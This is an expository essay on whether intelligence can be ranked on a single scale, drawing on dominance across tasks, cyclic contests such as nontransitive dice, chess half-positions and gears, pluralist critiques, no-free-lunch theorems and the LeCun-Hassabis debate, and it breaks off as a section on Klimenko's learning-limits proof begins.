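# Can Intelligence Be Ranked on a Single Scale? Cyclic Contests, Many Abilities and Claims of Superintelligence

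## What it means to rank minds

People commonly treat intelligence as something one mind can have more of than another. Psychologists report IQ scores, pet owners argue over whether dogs are cleverer than cats, and AI companies publish tables that rank models. These habits suggest that all minds can be ranked on a single scale, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a scale exists.

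The disagreement matters for predictions about machines because many of those predictions are comparisons. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

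Most writers now use the word superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined more than once. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. In a later piece for the website Edge, he wrote of "every significant cognitive domain". The most commonly cited version, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, and someone still has to decide which domains are "of interest".

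Although all these definitions go domain by domain, forecasts often don't. In the same 2014 book, Bostrom describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline in general ability, reaches that baseline, later matches the combined intellect of humanity and finally far exceeds it. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this picture, which they call the linear model. In this model, all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent.

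### Comparing and measuring

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "has beaten at chess" is not, because Anna may have beaten Boris and Boris may have beaten Clara while Clara has beaten Anna. These results form a cycle, or closed chain of wins, and a relation that allows cycles is called intransitive.

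A total order is a transitive ranking in which any two items can be compared, like the usual order of numbers. A partial order is also transitive but leaves some pairs uncompared. For example, descent places a grandmother before her grandchildren but places neither of two cousins before the other. The ladder of minds would be a total order, except that two minds could share a rung.

Even a total order gives less information than a measurement. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2022) treats comparison as more fundamental than measurement. Anything people can properly measure they can also compare, because any two numbers can be ordered, but some things can be compared without being measurable. A comparison may cover only some pairs, or it may cover all of them without supplying a natural unit. Scratch tests on minerals, for example,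 show that diamond is harder than quartz but not how much harder.

Claims of an intelligence explosion also depend on how minds are ranked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of exponential growth in intelligence needs a linear ordering on its vertical axis, since otherwise intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially. But an ordering doesn't determine the rate of growth. Suppose four successive machines have intelligence levels 1, 2, 4 and 8. Relabeling those levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 keeps the machines in the same order but makes the growth linear. Anyone who claims a particular rate of growth therefore needs a unit as well as a ranking.

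### When neither mind is ahead

A ranking can fail in two ways. One is that some pairs can't be ranked against each other. For example, suppose four systems are each scored out of 100 on three tasks.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Y | 70 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Z | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| W | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

One system dominates another across tasks when it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. X does better than Y on the first and third tasks and worse on the second, so neither dominates the other. Neither system dominates in the pairs X and Z or Y and Z either. W dominates all three. A footnote in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) uses the same idea to explain that increasing an agent's intelligence means improving it on one or more dimensions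 without making it worse on any.

Dominance is transitive. If system A is at least as good as B on every task, and B is at least as good as C on every task, then A is at least as good as C on every task. Dominance therefore can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Its only weakness as a ranking is that it often leaves two systems unranked, because each is better than the other at some task.

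No answer is different from a tie. Raise X by one mark on every task, to 91, 51 and 71. The improved X clearly dominates the old one. If the old X had been exactly level with Y, the improved X would now be ahead of Y, and it isn't: Y still leads on the second task by a wide margin. Equal averages of 70 make the three systems look level when they are merely different. (One can of course force an order by weighting the tasks or letting each task cast a vote, and whether anyone can do this without arbitrary choices is a separate dispute.)

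Wang runs into the problem with his own reasoning system, NARS. He thinks comparisons between versions of it yield only a partial order, because which version does better may depend on the environment and the task. He still suggests a way to turn comparisons into a number, by defining a system's IQ as the percentage of the systems compared with it that it is more intelligent than. If dominance is the test of "more intelligent", W in the table gets 100, and X, Y and Z each get 0. Suppose a weak fifth system is added, with marks of 60, 40 and 60. X dominates it, but Y and Z do not, because it beats Y on the third task and Z on the first. X's IQ therefore rises above zero while Y's and Z's stay at zero, although none of the three has changed. Wang grants that such a figure has only temporary value, since the set of comparable systems changes. The example suggests that the percentile can also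 rank X above Y even though X does not dominate Y.

Real cases of incomparability are easy to find. Bostrom considered whether companies or the scientific community might already count as superintelligent, since they can do tasks that no individual could. He concluded that they don't, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Like X and Y, the scientific community and a single physicist each do better than the other at some tasks, but the community's abilities are far more uneven.

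Kevin Kelly argues, in an essay that The New Atlantis summarises, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. The premise may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow. W is ahead of X in a clear sense even though the three tasks are three dimensions. Kelly's conclusion also requires that no machine will ever be ahead of humans in the way that W is ahead of X, and a definition of intelligence cannot settle whether that is true.

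The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. Being optimal is enough where performance has a ceiling. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) always draw, so not even a superintelligence can beat a competent human at it. Dominance as defined above also allows ties in some domains, provided there is a lead in at least one, but it rules out even a small loss in any. Bostrom's "virtually all" is more lenient because it allows some losses.

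### When the winners form a ring

The other way for a ranking to fail is a cycle. Here every pair has a verdict, and the verdicts do not fit together. The neatest illustration uses three six-sided dice with unusual numbers:

- A: 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9
- B: 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8
- C: 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7

Two players each roll one die, and the higher number wins. Die A has the faces 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number appearing twice. Any two dice can land in 36 equally likely combinations. When A meets B, A's 9s beat every face of B (12 wins) and its 2s and 4s beat only the 1s (8 wins). When B meets C, B's 8s beat every face of C (12 wins) and its 6s beat the 3s and 5s (8 wins). When C meets A, C's 5s and 7s beat the 2s and 4s (16 wins) and its 3s beat the 2s (4 wins). The total is 20 wins in each case, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability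 of 5/9.

These dice all average exactly 5, so scoring them by their averages gives a three-way tie and doesn't show that each die usually beats one of the other two and usually loses to the third. The averages can also change without affecting who wins, because a throw depends only on which number is larger, not on the size of the gap. Changing both 9s on A to 90 raises its average to 32, but A wins and loses exactly the same throws as before, since a 9 already beat everything on the other two dice.

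When dominance leaves some pairs of systems unranked, we can always complete the ranking. But several orders are consistent with dominance, including W, X, Y, Z and W, Z, Y, X, and dominance gives no reason to prefer one. By contrast, the cycle among the dice rules out any consistent ranking, because every order places at least one die above a die that usually beats it.

A cycle among some competitors rules out a complete ranking, but one competitor can still beat all the others. For example, a fourth die with a 10 on every face would beat A, B and C on every throw, while those three would still beat one another in a cycle. The example does not show that such a winner exists in any contest we care about.

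### Strategies and the agents who choose them

A die is a strategy, a fixed way of playing, whereas an agent chooses among strategies and may change its choice. A cycle among strategies therefore does not by itself create a cycle among agents.

If two people play with the three dice and one picks first in full view of the other, the second player can always choose a die that beats the first player's five times in nine. If they swap the order of choosing, the other person gets the advantage, because it comes from seeing the first player's choice and not from being the better player.

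If both players choose in secret, it is sensible to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses every round to anyone who notices. A player using a mixed strategy instead chooses among strategies at random, with set probabilities. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Playing each move a third of the time averages zero against rock, because paper wins, scissors lose and rock draws. It also averages zero against paper, scissors or any combination of the three, so no opponent can gain on it in the long run. Any other mix can be exploited. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of a quarter of a point per round.

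Rock, paper and scissors form a perfect cycle, but an agent that can play all three can avoid losing on average by choosing among them at random with equal probability, which an agent that can only play rock cannot do. This is one reason to doubt that a cycle among strategies makes all players equally good. However, the random mix only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while an observant player would switch to paper and win every round from then on.

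Ranking agents instead of strategies does not rule out cycles, because an agent's rule for choosing strategies is itself a strategy in a larger game. For example, a player who bets that opponents will repeat their last move does well against those who do and badly against anyone who expects that bet. Such rules could form a cycle, and we have to look at results to find out whether the rules that people and programs actually follow do so.

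### Four views and three questions

These possibilities have led to four positions. Pluralists such as Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that intelligence is the capacity to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and that any weighting that combines these into one quantity is arbitrary. Critics who start from contests argue that wins among capable competitors form cycles, so beating one rival doesn't settle anyone's overall rank. Defenders of a single scale, among them Legg and Hutter, reply that one can add up performance across a broad enough range of situations. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from a definition very close to the pluralists': "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Others hold that a machine that stood to us as W stands to X would be superintelligent whether or not anyone could rank the minds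 below it.

They differ on three questions. The first is how cyclic real contests are, as opposed to dice and playground games. If cycles are rare, or occur mainly among weak players, the argument from contests is much weaker. The second is whether abilities tend to rise together, so that a mind strong in one area is usually strong in others. If they do, profiles like those of X, Y and Z will be uncommon and a single number will lose little information. The third is whether, when abilities don't rise together, anyone can combine many results into one ranking without choices that another reasonable person would make differently.

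## The case that intelligence has no single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected to a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog, The Technium. He thinks most people picture intelligence as something like loudness. A small animal has a little of it, a genius has a lot, and a machine could have more. Kelly compares this picture to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and humans at the top. He says that ladder is a myth because every living species, whether cockroach or human, comes from an equally long line of ancestors that all managed to reproduce, and is in that sense equally evolved.

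A tortoise and a cheetah also have equally long ancestries, but we can still rank them by speed, so Kelly needs some evidence that intelligence is unlike speed. He imagines trying to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such order. Zoologists instead have many measures for many types of cognition. A squirrel, he writes, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, although it is dim in other ways.

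The lack of a measure is weak evidence, since someone may yet find one, as Kelly admits at the end of the essay. He also makes a prediction that is hard to reconcile with calling "smarter than humans" meaningless. He says that machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but that no single machine beats an average human at everything he or she does, and he expects the same of artificial minds. To predict this, he must already have a fair idea of what it would mean for a machine to be smarter than us. If Kelly is right about the machines, "smarter than humans" is false of them rather than meaningless.

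### Many goals, many environments

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more careful argument, and it does not depend on what zoologists have managed to measure. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a being can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody has a privileged way to sort these goals and environments into types, or to decide how much each type should count.
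4. So any single score for intelligence is one arbitrary composite among many that are about equally plausible.

Defenders of a single scale can accept the first premise, and the second is easy to support. Humans do well on the surface of the Earth, but almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. We can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. A dolphin that judged us by our echolocation would rate us poorly, and the two philosophers suspect that we often judge machines just as unfairly.

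For the third premise, they imagine someone trying to build the score. This person would list the types of task, weight each one, measure how well a system does on each, and combine the results with a formula, perhaps one that heavily penalises incompetence at anything important. The resulting Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

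*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) gives an example in which system A scores 1.0 on one test and 0 on another, while system B scores 0.5 on both. Which system ranks higher depends on the formula used to combine the scores.

| How the two marks are combined | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 60% of the weight on the first test | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
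| 40% of the weight on the first test | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Marks multiplied together | 0 | 0.25 | B |

None of these formulas is silly. Multiplying, for instance, makes sense if a system is useless unless it can do both things.

Choosing which tasks to include raises the same problem as choosing their weights. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make computers do it. A score that includes verbal puzzles but leaves out this ability ignores a large part of what most people's minds do, but if we include it, someone has to decide how much it counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see the same difficulty in weighing accumulated knowledge against the ability to reason about something new.

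They add that a single number loses a great deal of information when different abilities are only weakly correlated. So the argument shows that a single score involves a choice, but how much that choice matters is an empirical question.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the ladder with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles our own. It may resemble ours only in how it behaves on tasks that need intelligence, or also in the mechanisms that produce the behavior. Dogs are more familiar to us in most respects than octopuses, and AI systems are stranger than either. Strangeness measures how much a mind differs from ours, so a strange mind is not necessarily less intelligent. They expect strange minds to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain,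 where the same mind may have a brilliant insight and make a mistake that few humans would make.

This affects what we can learn from a machine's mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments the philosophers cite, found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that humans can't see. Critics have often taken these failures as proof that such programs understand nothing, yet no one concludes that humans lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions.

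The same caution applies to a machine's successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may well go with other abilities, and an adult who did brilliantly at abstract puzzles could probably also follow a recipe. An adult who mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would probably have something badly wrong with them. But both inferences are based on our experience of other people, so we can't assume that either holds for a machine.

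Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this idea only to failures at single tasks or small ranges of tasks. By their definition, a system that failed at a wide range of tasks would lack broad ability, so their argument does not excuse every failure as mere strangeness.

### Realists and pluralists

Not all pluralists would accept that definition. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of views from realism to pluralism. The two differ on three points.

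| | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | One universal computational process | Many processes with no common measure |
| How to study it | Science can discover the process in general terms | Each process makes sense only in the setting where it developed |
| Whether systems can be ranked | Yes, by how well they approximate the process | No, such comparisons are impossible or meaningless |

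People can mix these positions. A researcher might believe there is one underlying process and still test machines one domain at a time, because no universal test is feasible yet.

The disagreement leads realists and pluralists to interpret the same results differently. When larger language models do better on many tests at once, realists see progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see better performance on those tests. When a model fails at long-term planning, realists tend to look for a missing component, while pluralists tend to look for a basic difference between how the model works and how we do.

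Pluralists often cite the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where an animal does better to use landmarks. A realist can reply that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "route planning" on creatures that are really doing different things. I doubt pluralists can claim both that the ant's method is bad for forests and that the animals have no task in common, because the first claim compares two methods of doing the same task, getting home.

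Much of an octopus's neural processing takes place in its arms, so pluralists ask what we should measure if intelligence is spread around the body. A realist can still measure what the whole animal manages to do, wherever the processing happens.

Strict pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If we may judge each creature only by how well it copes in its own niche, then every surviving species counts as intelligent, and the word becomes uninformative. They suggest assessing other properties instead, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficient it is given its surroundings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem by keeping one definition of intelligence for every kind of being and denying only that it yields a single number.

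Barack and Jaegle come closer to the strict view. They hold that intelligence belongs only to an agent together with its context, and they illustrate this with two imaginary toolmakers. Fred is a master of stone axes in the Mousterian culture of the Old Stone Age, with years of apprenticeship and experiment. George lives in the year 3000, where he half-attentively presses buttons in an automated factory and turns out far better tools than Fred could. It would be odd to give George alone the credit for the tools, since the factory does most of the toolmaking. It would also be rash to assume that Fred would be running the company if he had been raised in George's world, because some of what made him successful was specific to his own time.

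Even they allow some comparisons. One agent in its context can be better than another at a given task, and anyone who chooses a way of adding up results across tasks can compare the totals. But they reject a single ranking that covers all agents, contexts and tasks.

### No free lunch

Some critics think the matter is settled by mathematics, namely the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. The version for search problems covers methods that look for good values of an unknown function by examining one point at a time, never the same point twice. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) states that all such methods perform identically on average across all possible functions, at every step of the search. On this average, which counts each function equally, a method that always climbs toward better values does no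 better than one that picks points blindly.

A small example shows why this is true. Suppose each of three boxes either contains a coin or is empty, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. A searcher opens one box at a time until a coin turns up. The first box opened has a coin half the time, whichever box it is, and after two boxes the searcher has found a coin three quarters of the time. Opening a box reveals nothing about the others, so no search order is better than any other.

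Now suppose that coins always fill the row from the right. Only four arrangements remain: no coins, one, two or three. If these are equally likely, a searcher who starts on the right finds a coin on the first try three times in four, and one who starts on the left only one time in four. So a little structure in the world can make one search method better than another.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all methods tie on a finite set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and shuffling the values in any one of them always produces another problem in the set. The eight arrangements of coins meet this condition, but the four do not, because shuffling could move a single coin from the right-hand box to the middle one, and that arrangement never occurs. They report that the sets of problems people face in practice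 are unlikely to meet it either.

So the theorem does not show that all minds deal equally well with the actual world, whose problems are not a uniform draw from all possible problems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution, which he uses as a tool for proving other results.

However, this reply does not establish a single scale either. Weighting every possible problem equally, which might look like the neutral choice, produces a tie between all methods. A ranking therefore requires weighting some problems more than others, and someone must choose the weights. Wolpert points out that without some assumption connecting the methods to the problems, we can't even justify cross-validation, the routine practice of judging a method by its results on data held back from training. Using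 "the problems that actually occur" is a sensible but incomplete answer, because a squirrel and a physicist face different problems.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel used the theorem against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, which he has since updated on his site The Intrinsic Perspective. He knows that the theorem doesn't account for how likely each problem is, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle": whatever makes a brain or an organism better at some things makes it worse at others. His example is a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for its toughness) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says we can define such a creature but nobody could build it, and he thinks the same is true of a superintelligence.

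But the superorganism has to meet a much higher standard than a superintelligence would, because it must beat every specialist in that specialist's own field, while a superintelligence only has to beat humans. A machine could come second to some dedicated program in every field and still be far ahead of any human in all of them.

Even if there is a point at which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, humans could be far below it. One reader commented on the essay that the theorems don't prevent humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Hoel partly revised his own view in a later note, accepting that single AI systems now do well across many tasks and predicting AI that is generally equivalent to humans in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

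### Do specialists beat generalists?

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong dismissed the theorems, arguing that nobody needs a mind that does well in all environments when one that does well in most would be enough. But he wondered whether a practical obstacle might have a similar effect. It might be very hard to build one mind that performs well in many domains, and generalists might turn out to be pitiful compared with specialists.

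Armstrong's own answer was that one could make a good generalist by networking specialists together. A machine that was very good at programming could also write a specialist for each new problem. He was not sure that either would work. Very different kinds of intelligence might be hard to connect, as people's awkward dealings with computers suggest, and a general talent for programming might itself require the general understanding that was in doubt.

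In a toy model, each mind has a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Multiplication favours balance, because one very low score greatly lowers the product. Three minds that take the same effort to build might score (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is the most powerful even though the rule favours balance.

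The result then depends on how well specialists combine. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combined perfectly, they would form (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes instead that they interfere with each other and form only (21, 21, 5). Their combined power is then 2,205, less than the 2,500 each specialist has alone.

These numbers are invented, and Armstrong claimed only that such a world is not impossible. He was still convinced that general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry. One commenter objected that humans learned to specialise in thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution produced a species specialised for any of them. The commenter took this to suggest that a generalist who then specialises is a fairly good design. Armstrong replied that a minimum of understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot, so human success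 doesn't prove that we are very general.

Armstrong's model fits awkwardly with the case against a single scale, because he ranks his minds by power "on a single convenient scale" and the specialist comes out on top. If specialists do beat generalists, that is a reason to expect lopsided minds, but not to think that minds can't be ranked, since saying that one kind of mind beats another already ranks them.

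### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that our own generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

LeCun's main example was chess, which humans play far worse than machines because we can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. Hassabis was more impressed that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess at all. He also accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he said a general system could in theory learn anything computable given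 enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains approximate such a system.

LeCun and three co-authors published a reply the following February, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that humans are general in either sense. They argue that we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because our memory, time and attention are finite, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards.

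Hassabis's point about learning in theory may be correct, but it can't help anyone rank minds. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop can compute whatever a supercomputer can. All the differences we care about reappear once we consider how long each takes, so the critics have the stronger argument on this point.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources is less successful. They say that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost nothing left for each, so specialists will outperform it. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a machine to be good at every possible task, but people care about a finite number of tasks, and some systems have more resources than others. A system with a thousand times the resources of a specialist could spend as much as the specialist does on each of a thousand tasks.

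LeCun disagrees with those who say that minds can't be compared, and his chess example is itself a confident comparison. He and his colleagues propose the goal of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do, and they want to measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks and decide what counts as important, a kind of choice that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary.

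### Does "no privileged weighting" mean "no comparison"?

Suppose that Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right and no weighting of tasks is privileged. It does not follow that we can't compare any two minds, because some comparisons come out the same under every weighting. If A dominates B across the tasks, then A has the higher weighted average whatever positive weights we choose. The gap between the averages is

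w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

where each w is the weight of a task and each a and b are the two systems' marks on it. No term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the total is positive. Model X and Model Y may disagree about how far A is ahead, but they can't disagree about who is ahead.

One system can reasonably be ranked above another without beating it on every task. Suppose that A leads B by 10 marks on ninety-nine tasks and trails by 5 marks on the hundredth. B then has the higher weighted average only if the hundredth task carries more than two thirds of the total weight. Someone could choose such a weighting, but they would need to justify it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar judgement when they concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than we are by almost any plausible metric.

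I think a pluralist's best reply is that dominance still depends on the list of tasks, even though it doesn't depend on how they are weighted. An adult human might dominate a squirrel on a list that psychologists drew up, but not if we add remembering the locations of several thousand acorns. Dividing tasks more finely can have the same effect, since a system that is better at arithmetic overall may be worse at long division. With an unlimited list, dominance between two very different creatures would probably be rare.

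But this reply is much less effective when the comparison is limited to particular abilities. If the question is whether a machine could outperform us at science, engineering, persuasion and strategy, it hardly matters that squirrels would still be better with acorns. Humans chose those four fields, and a dolphin might choose others, so the comparison is relative to our interests. It is still meaningful, and the machine could still outperform us.

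Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that we will remain better at some tasks than machines built differently from us, so they expect lopsided systems rather than one that surpasses us at virtually everything. They may be right, but their argument about weights doesn't support the prediction. If a machine improved at its weakest tasks until it surpassed us at those too, the prediction would be wrong, but all three of their premises could still be true.

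## The case from rock-paper-scissors contests

Pluralists doubt that results on different tasks can be combined into one score. Other critics go further and argue that even a single contest may have no best competitor. If every player of a game loses to some other player, then no player is the best, including a machine that defeats the reigning champion.

The psychologist Alexander Poddiakov, whose name some journals spell Poddyakov, has collected many contests of this kind. Poddyakov (2006), in *Intransitive Character of Superiority Relations and Decision-making*, argued that superiority is transitive only when the things we compare do not interact. Two high jumpers can jump on different days and still be ranked by the heights they clear, and heights can't form a cycle. But a wrestler's success depends on the opponent, and a hold that works on a heavy man may fail on a quick one.

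This rule is only roughly right. The teams in a tug-of-war interact, yet if the heavier team always wins, the results are transitive. And the three dice described earlier form a cycle even though no die affects how another lands. In *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, Poddiakov gives a similar case with three groups of people whose IQ scores follow the numbers on those dice. When one person is picked at random from each of two groups and their scores are compared, the groups form the same cycle as the dice, although every person has a place on one scale. Results are guaranteed to be transitive if each competitor has a single number that stays the same in every contest and the higher number wins.

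People often assume, without checking, that a best option exists. Poddiakov recounts an exercise in which a teacher named Howard had his students bet their own money on a set of cyclic dice. The students looked for the best die, although none existed. A sensible gambler choosing between two of these dice has to take A over B, B over C and C over A, even though Steven Pinker has called intransitive preferences "the epitome of irrationality".

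### Chess positions and gearwheels

Cycles also occur in chess, where chance plays no part. Poddiakov (2022), in *Intransitively Winning Chess Players' Positions*, splits a chess position into two halves, White's pieces on their squares and Black's on theirs. He designed two white halves, A and C, and two black ones, B and D, and paired them on a board, always with White to move. A player should prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. A white half can only be paired with a black one, so no shorter cycle is possible. Alexander Filatov later built a version in which each side has only a king and one other piece, and showed that the number of such cycles in chess is astronomically large.

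So nobody can give each half a fixed value of its own. A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, C more than D and D more than A, which would make A worth more than itself. Poddiakov contrasts chess with The Magicians, a simple card game he invented for studying children's reasoning. In that game, a player can value the friendly cards without looking at the hostile ones, and no cycles arise.

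He also admits that the cycles in chess hardly matter for practical play, since the four pairings can't all arise in one ordinary game. Whole positions, with both sides' pieces on the board, are still transitive, because each one is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. A more serious limit is that the cycles are among half-positions, not players. Poddiakov himself cites a classical theorem, named after Zermelo and von Neumann, that games like chess have a solution in fixed strategies. This means there is a flawless way to play chess, and anyone who followed it could never lose a match in which the players swap colours. A game can therefore contain vast numbers of these cycles and still allow an unbeatable player.

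*Intransitive Machines* (Poddiakov, 2018) shows a cycle in its simplest form with three shafts, each of which has room for three gearwheels but carries only a large one and a small one.

| Shaft | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Small | Empty |
| B | Empty | Large | Small |
| C | Small | Empty | Large |

When A and B are side by side, only A's small wheel and B's large one meet, in the second place. A small wheel driven by a large one has to turn faster, so A turns faster than B. If B's large wheel has 40 teeth and A's small one has 20, A turns twice for every turn of B. In the third place B's small wheel meets C's large one, so B turns faster than C. In the first place C's small wheel meets A's large one, so C turns faster than A. If someone joins all three shafts at once, they jam.

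We can rank a cheetah above a tortoise by speed because each animal has its own speed, but none of these shafts has a speed of its own. The critics suspect that "smarter than" sometimes describes a pairing rather than either party, as "turns faster than" does here. The gears prove that such relations exist, but Poddiakov had to design them for the purpose. He also mentions a more natural example, televised robot combat, where lifting robots tend to beat spinning ones, spinners tend to beat plain wedges, and wedges often beat lifters. Nobody had studied this scientifically when he wrote.

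### Why competition produces cycles

A. Y. Klimenko, an engineer at the University of Queensland, thinks we should expect cycles almost everywhere, not just where someone has built them in. In *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, Klimenko (2015) identifies two common causes. One is imprecise comparison. A judge who can't tell A from B, or B from C, may still be able to tell A from C, so "as good as" does not carry over from one pair to the next.

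The other cause is that contests usually depend on more than one quality. Suppose each pair of the systems X, Y and Z from the earlier table plays a match of three rounds, one on each task. X beats Y on the first and third tasks, Y beats Z on the first and second, and Z beats X on the second and third. The three systems, which could not be ranked by dominance, therefore form a cycle when they play each other.

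One can still rank the members of a cycle by their average result against a group of opponents, but the ranking depends on the group. The table gives the average score per round of rock, paper and scissors against three groups of opponents, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Field | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Half paper, a quarter each of the others | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
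| Half scissors, a quarter each of the others | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Rock can rank first, second or last, depending on the other competitors. Klimenko proves that whenever there is a cycle, which of at least two competitors ranks higher depends on the group they are compared against. If wins are transitive and only wins count, a stronger competitor never ranks below a weaker one in any group.

Cycles also affect how a population changes over time. *Complex competitive systems and competitive thermodynamics* (Klimenko, 2013) reviews simulations in which elements compete in pairs and the loser takes on the winner's properties, with random changes that are mostly for the worse. An element's fitness depends on its competitors. When the rules are transitive, the population tends to become more competitive, but when they are strongly intransitive, it can cycle instead. A series of champions that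 each beat the last one is therefore weak evidence of progress, since scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, but rock beats scissors.

Klimenko's biological example is the Isthmus of Panama, which joined the two Americas around three million years ago. North American animals did better on the whole, both at home and as invaders of the south. Yet sloths and armadillos, which don't look like formidable competitors, moved north and established themselves there. Klimenko takes this as a sign that competitiveness is relative and intransitive. But the example doesn't establish a cycle, because nobody has shown that sloths defeat a northern species that defeats another species that defeats sloths. The sloths may simply have eaten what nothing else was eating, in which case they and the northern animals are hard to rank, like X and Y. Certain bacteria and lizards are better examples, because biologists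 have found three competing types that beat one another in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do.

### A proof that no algorithm beats every opponent

The most ambitious version of the argument is mathematical. Klimenko and Klimenko (2020), in *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments*, ask whether an AI with enough resources could always get the best possible result in a game.

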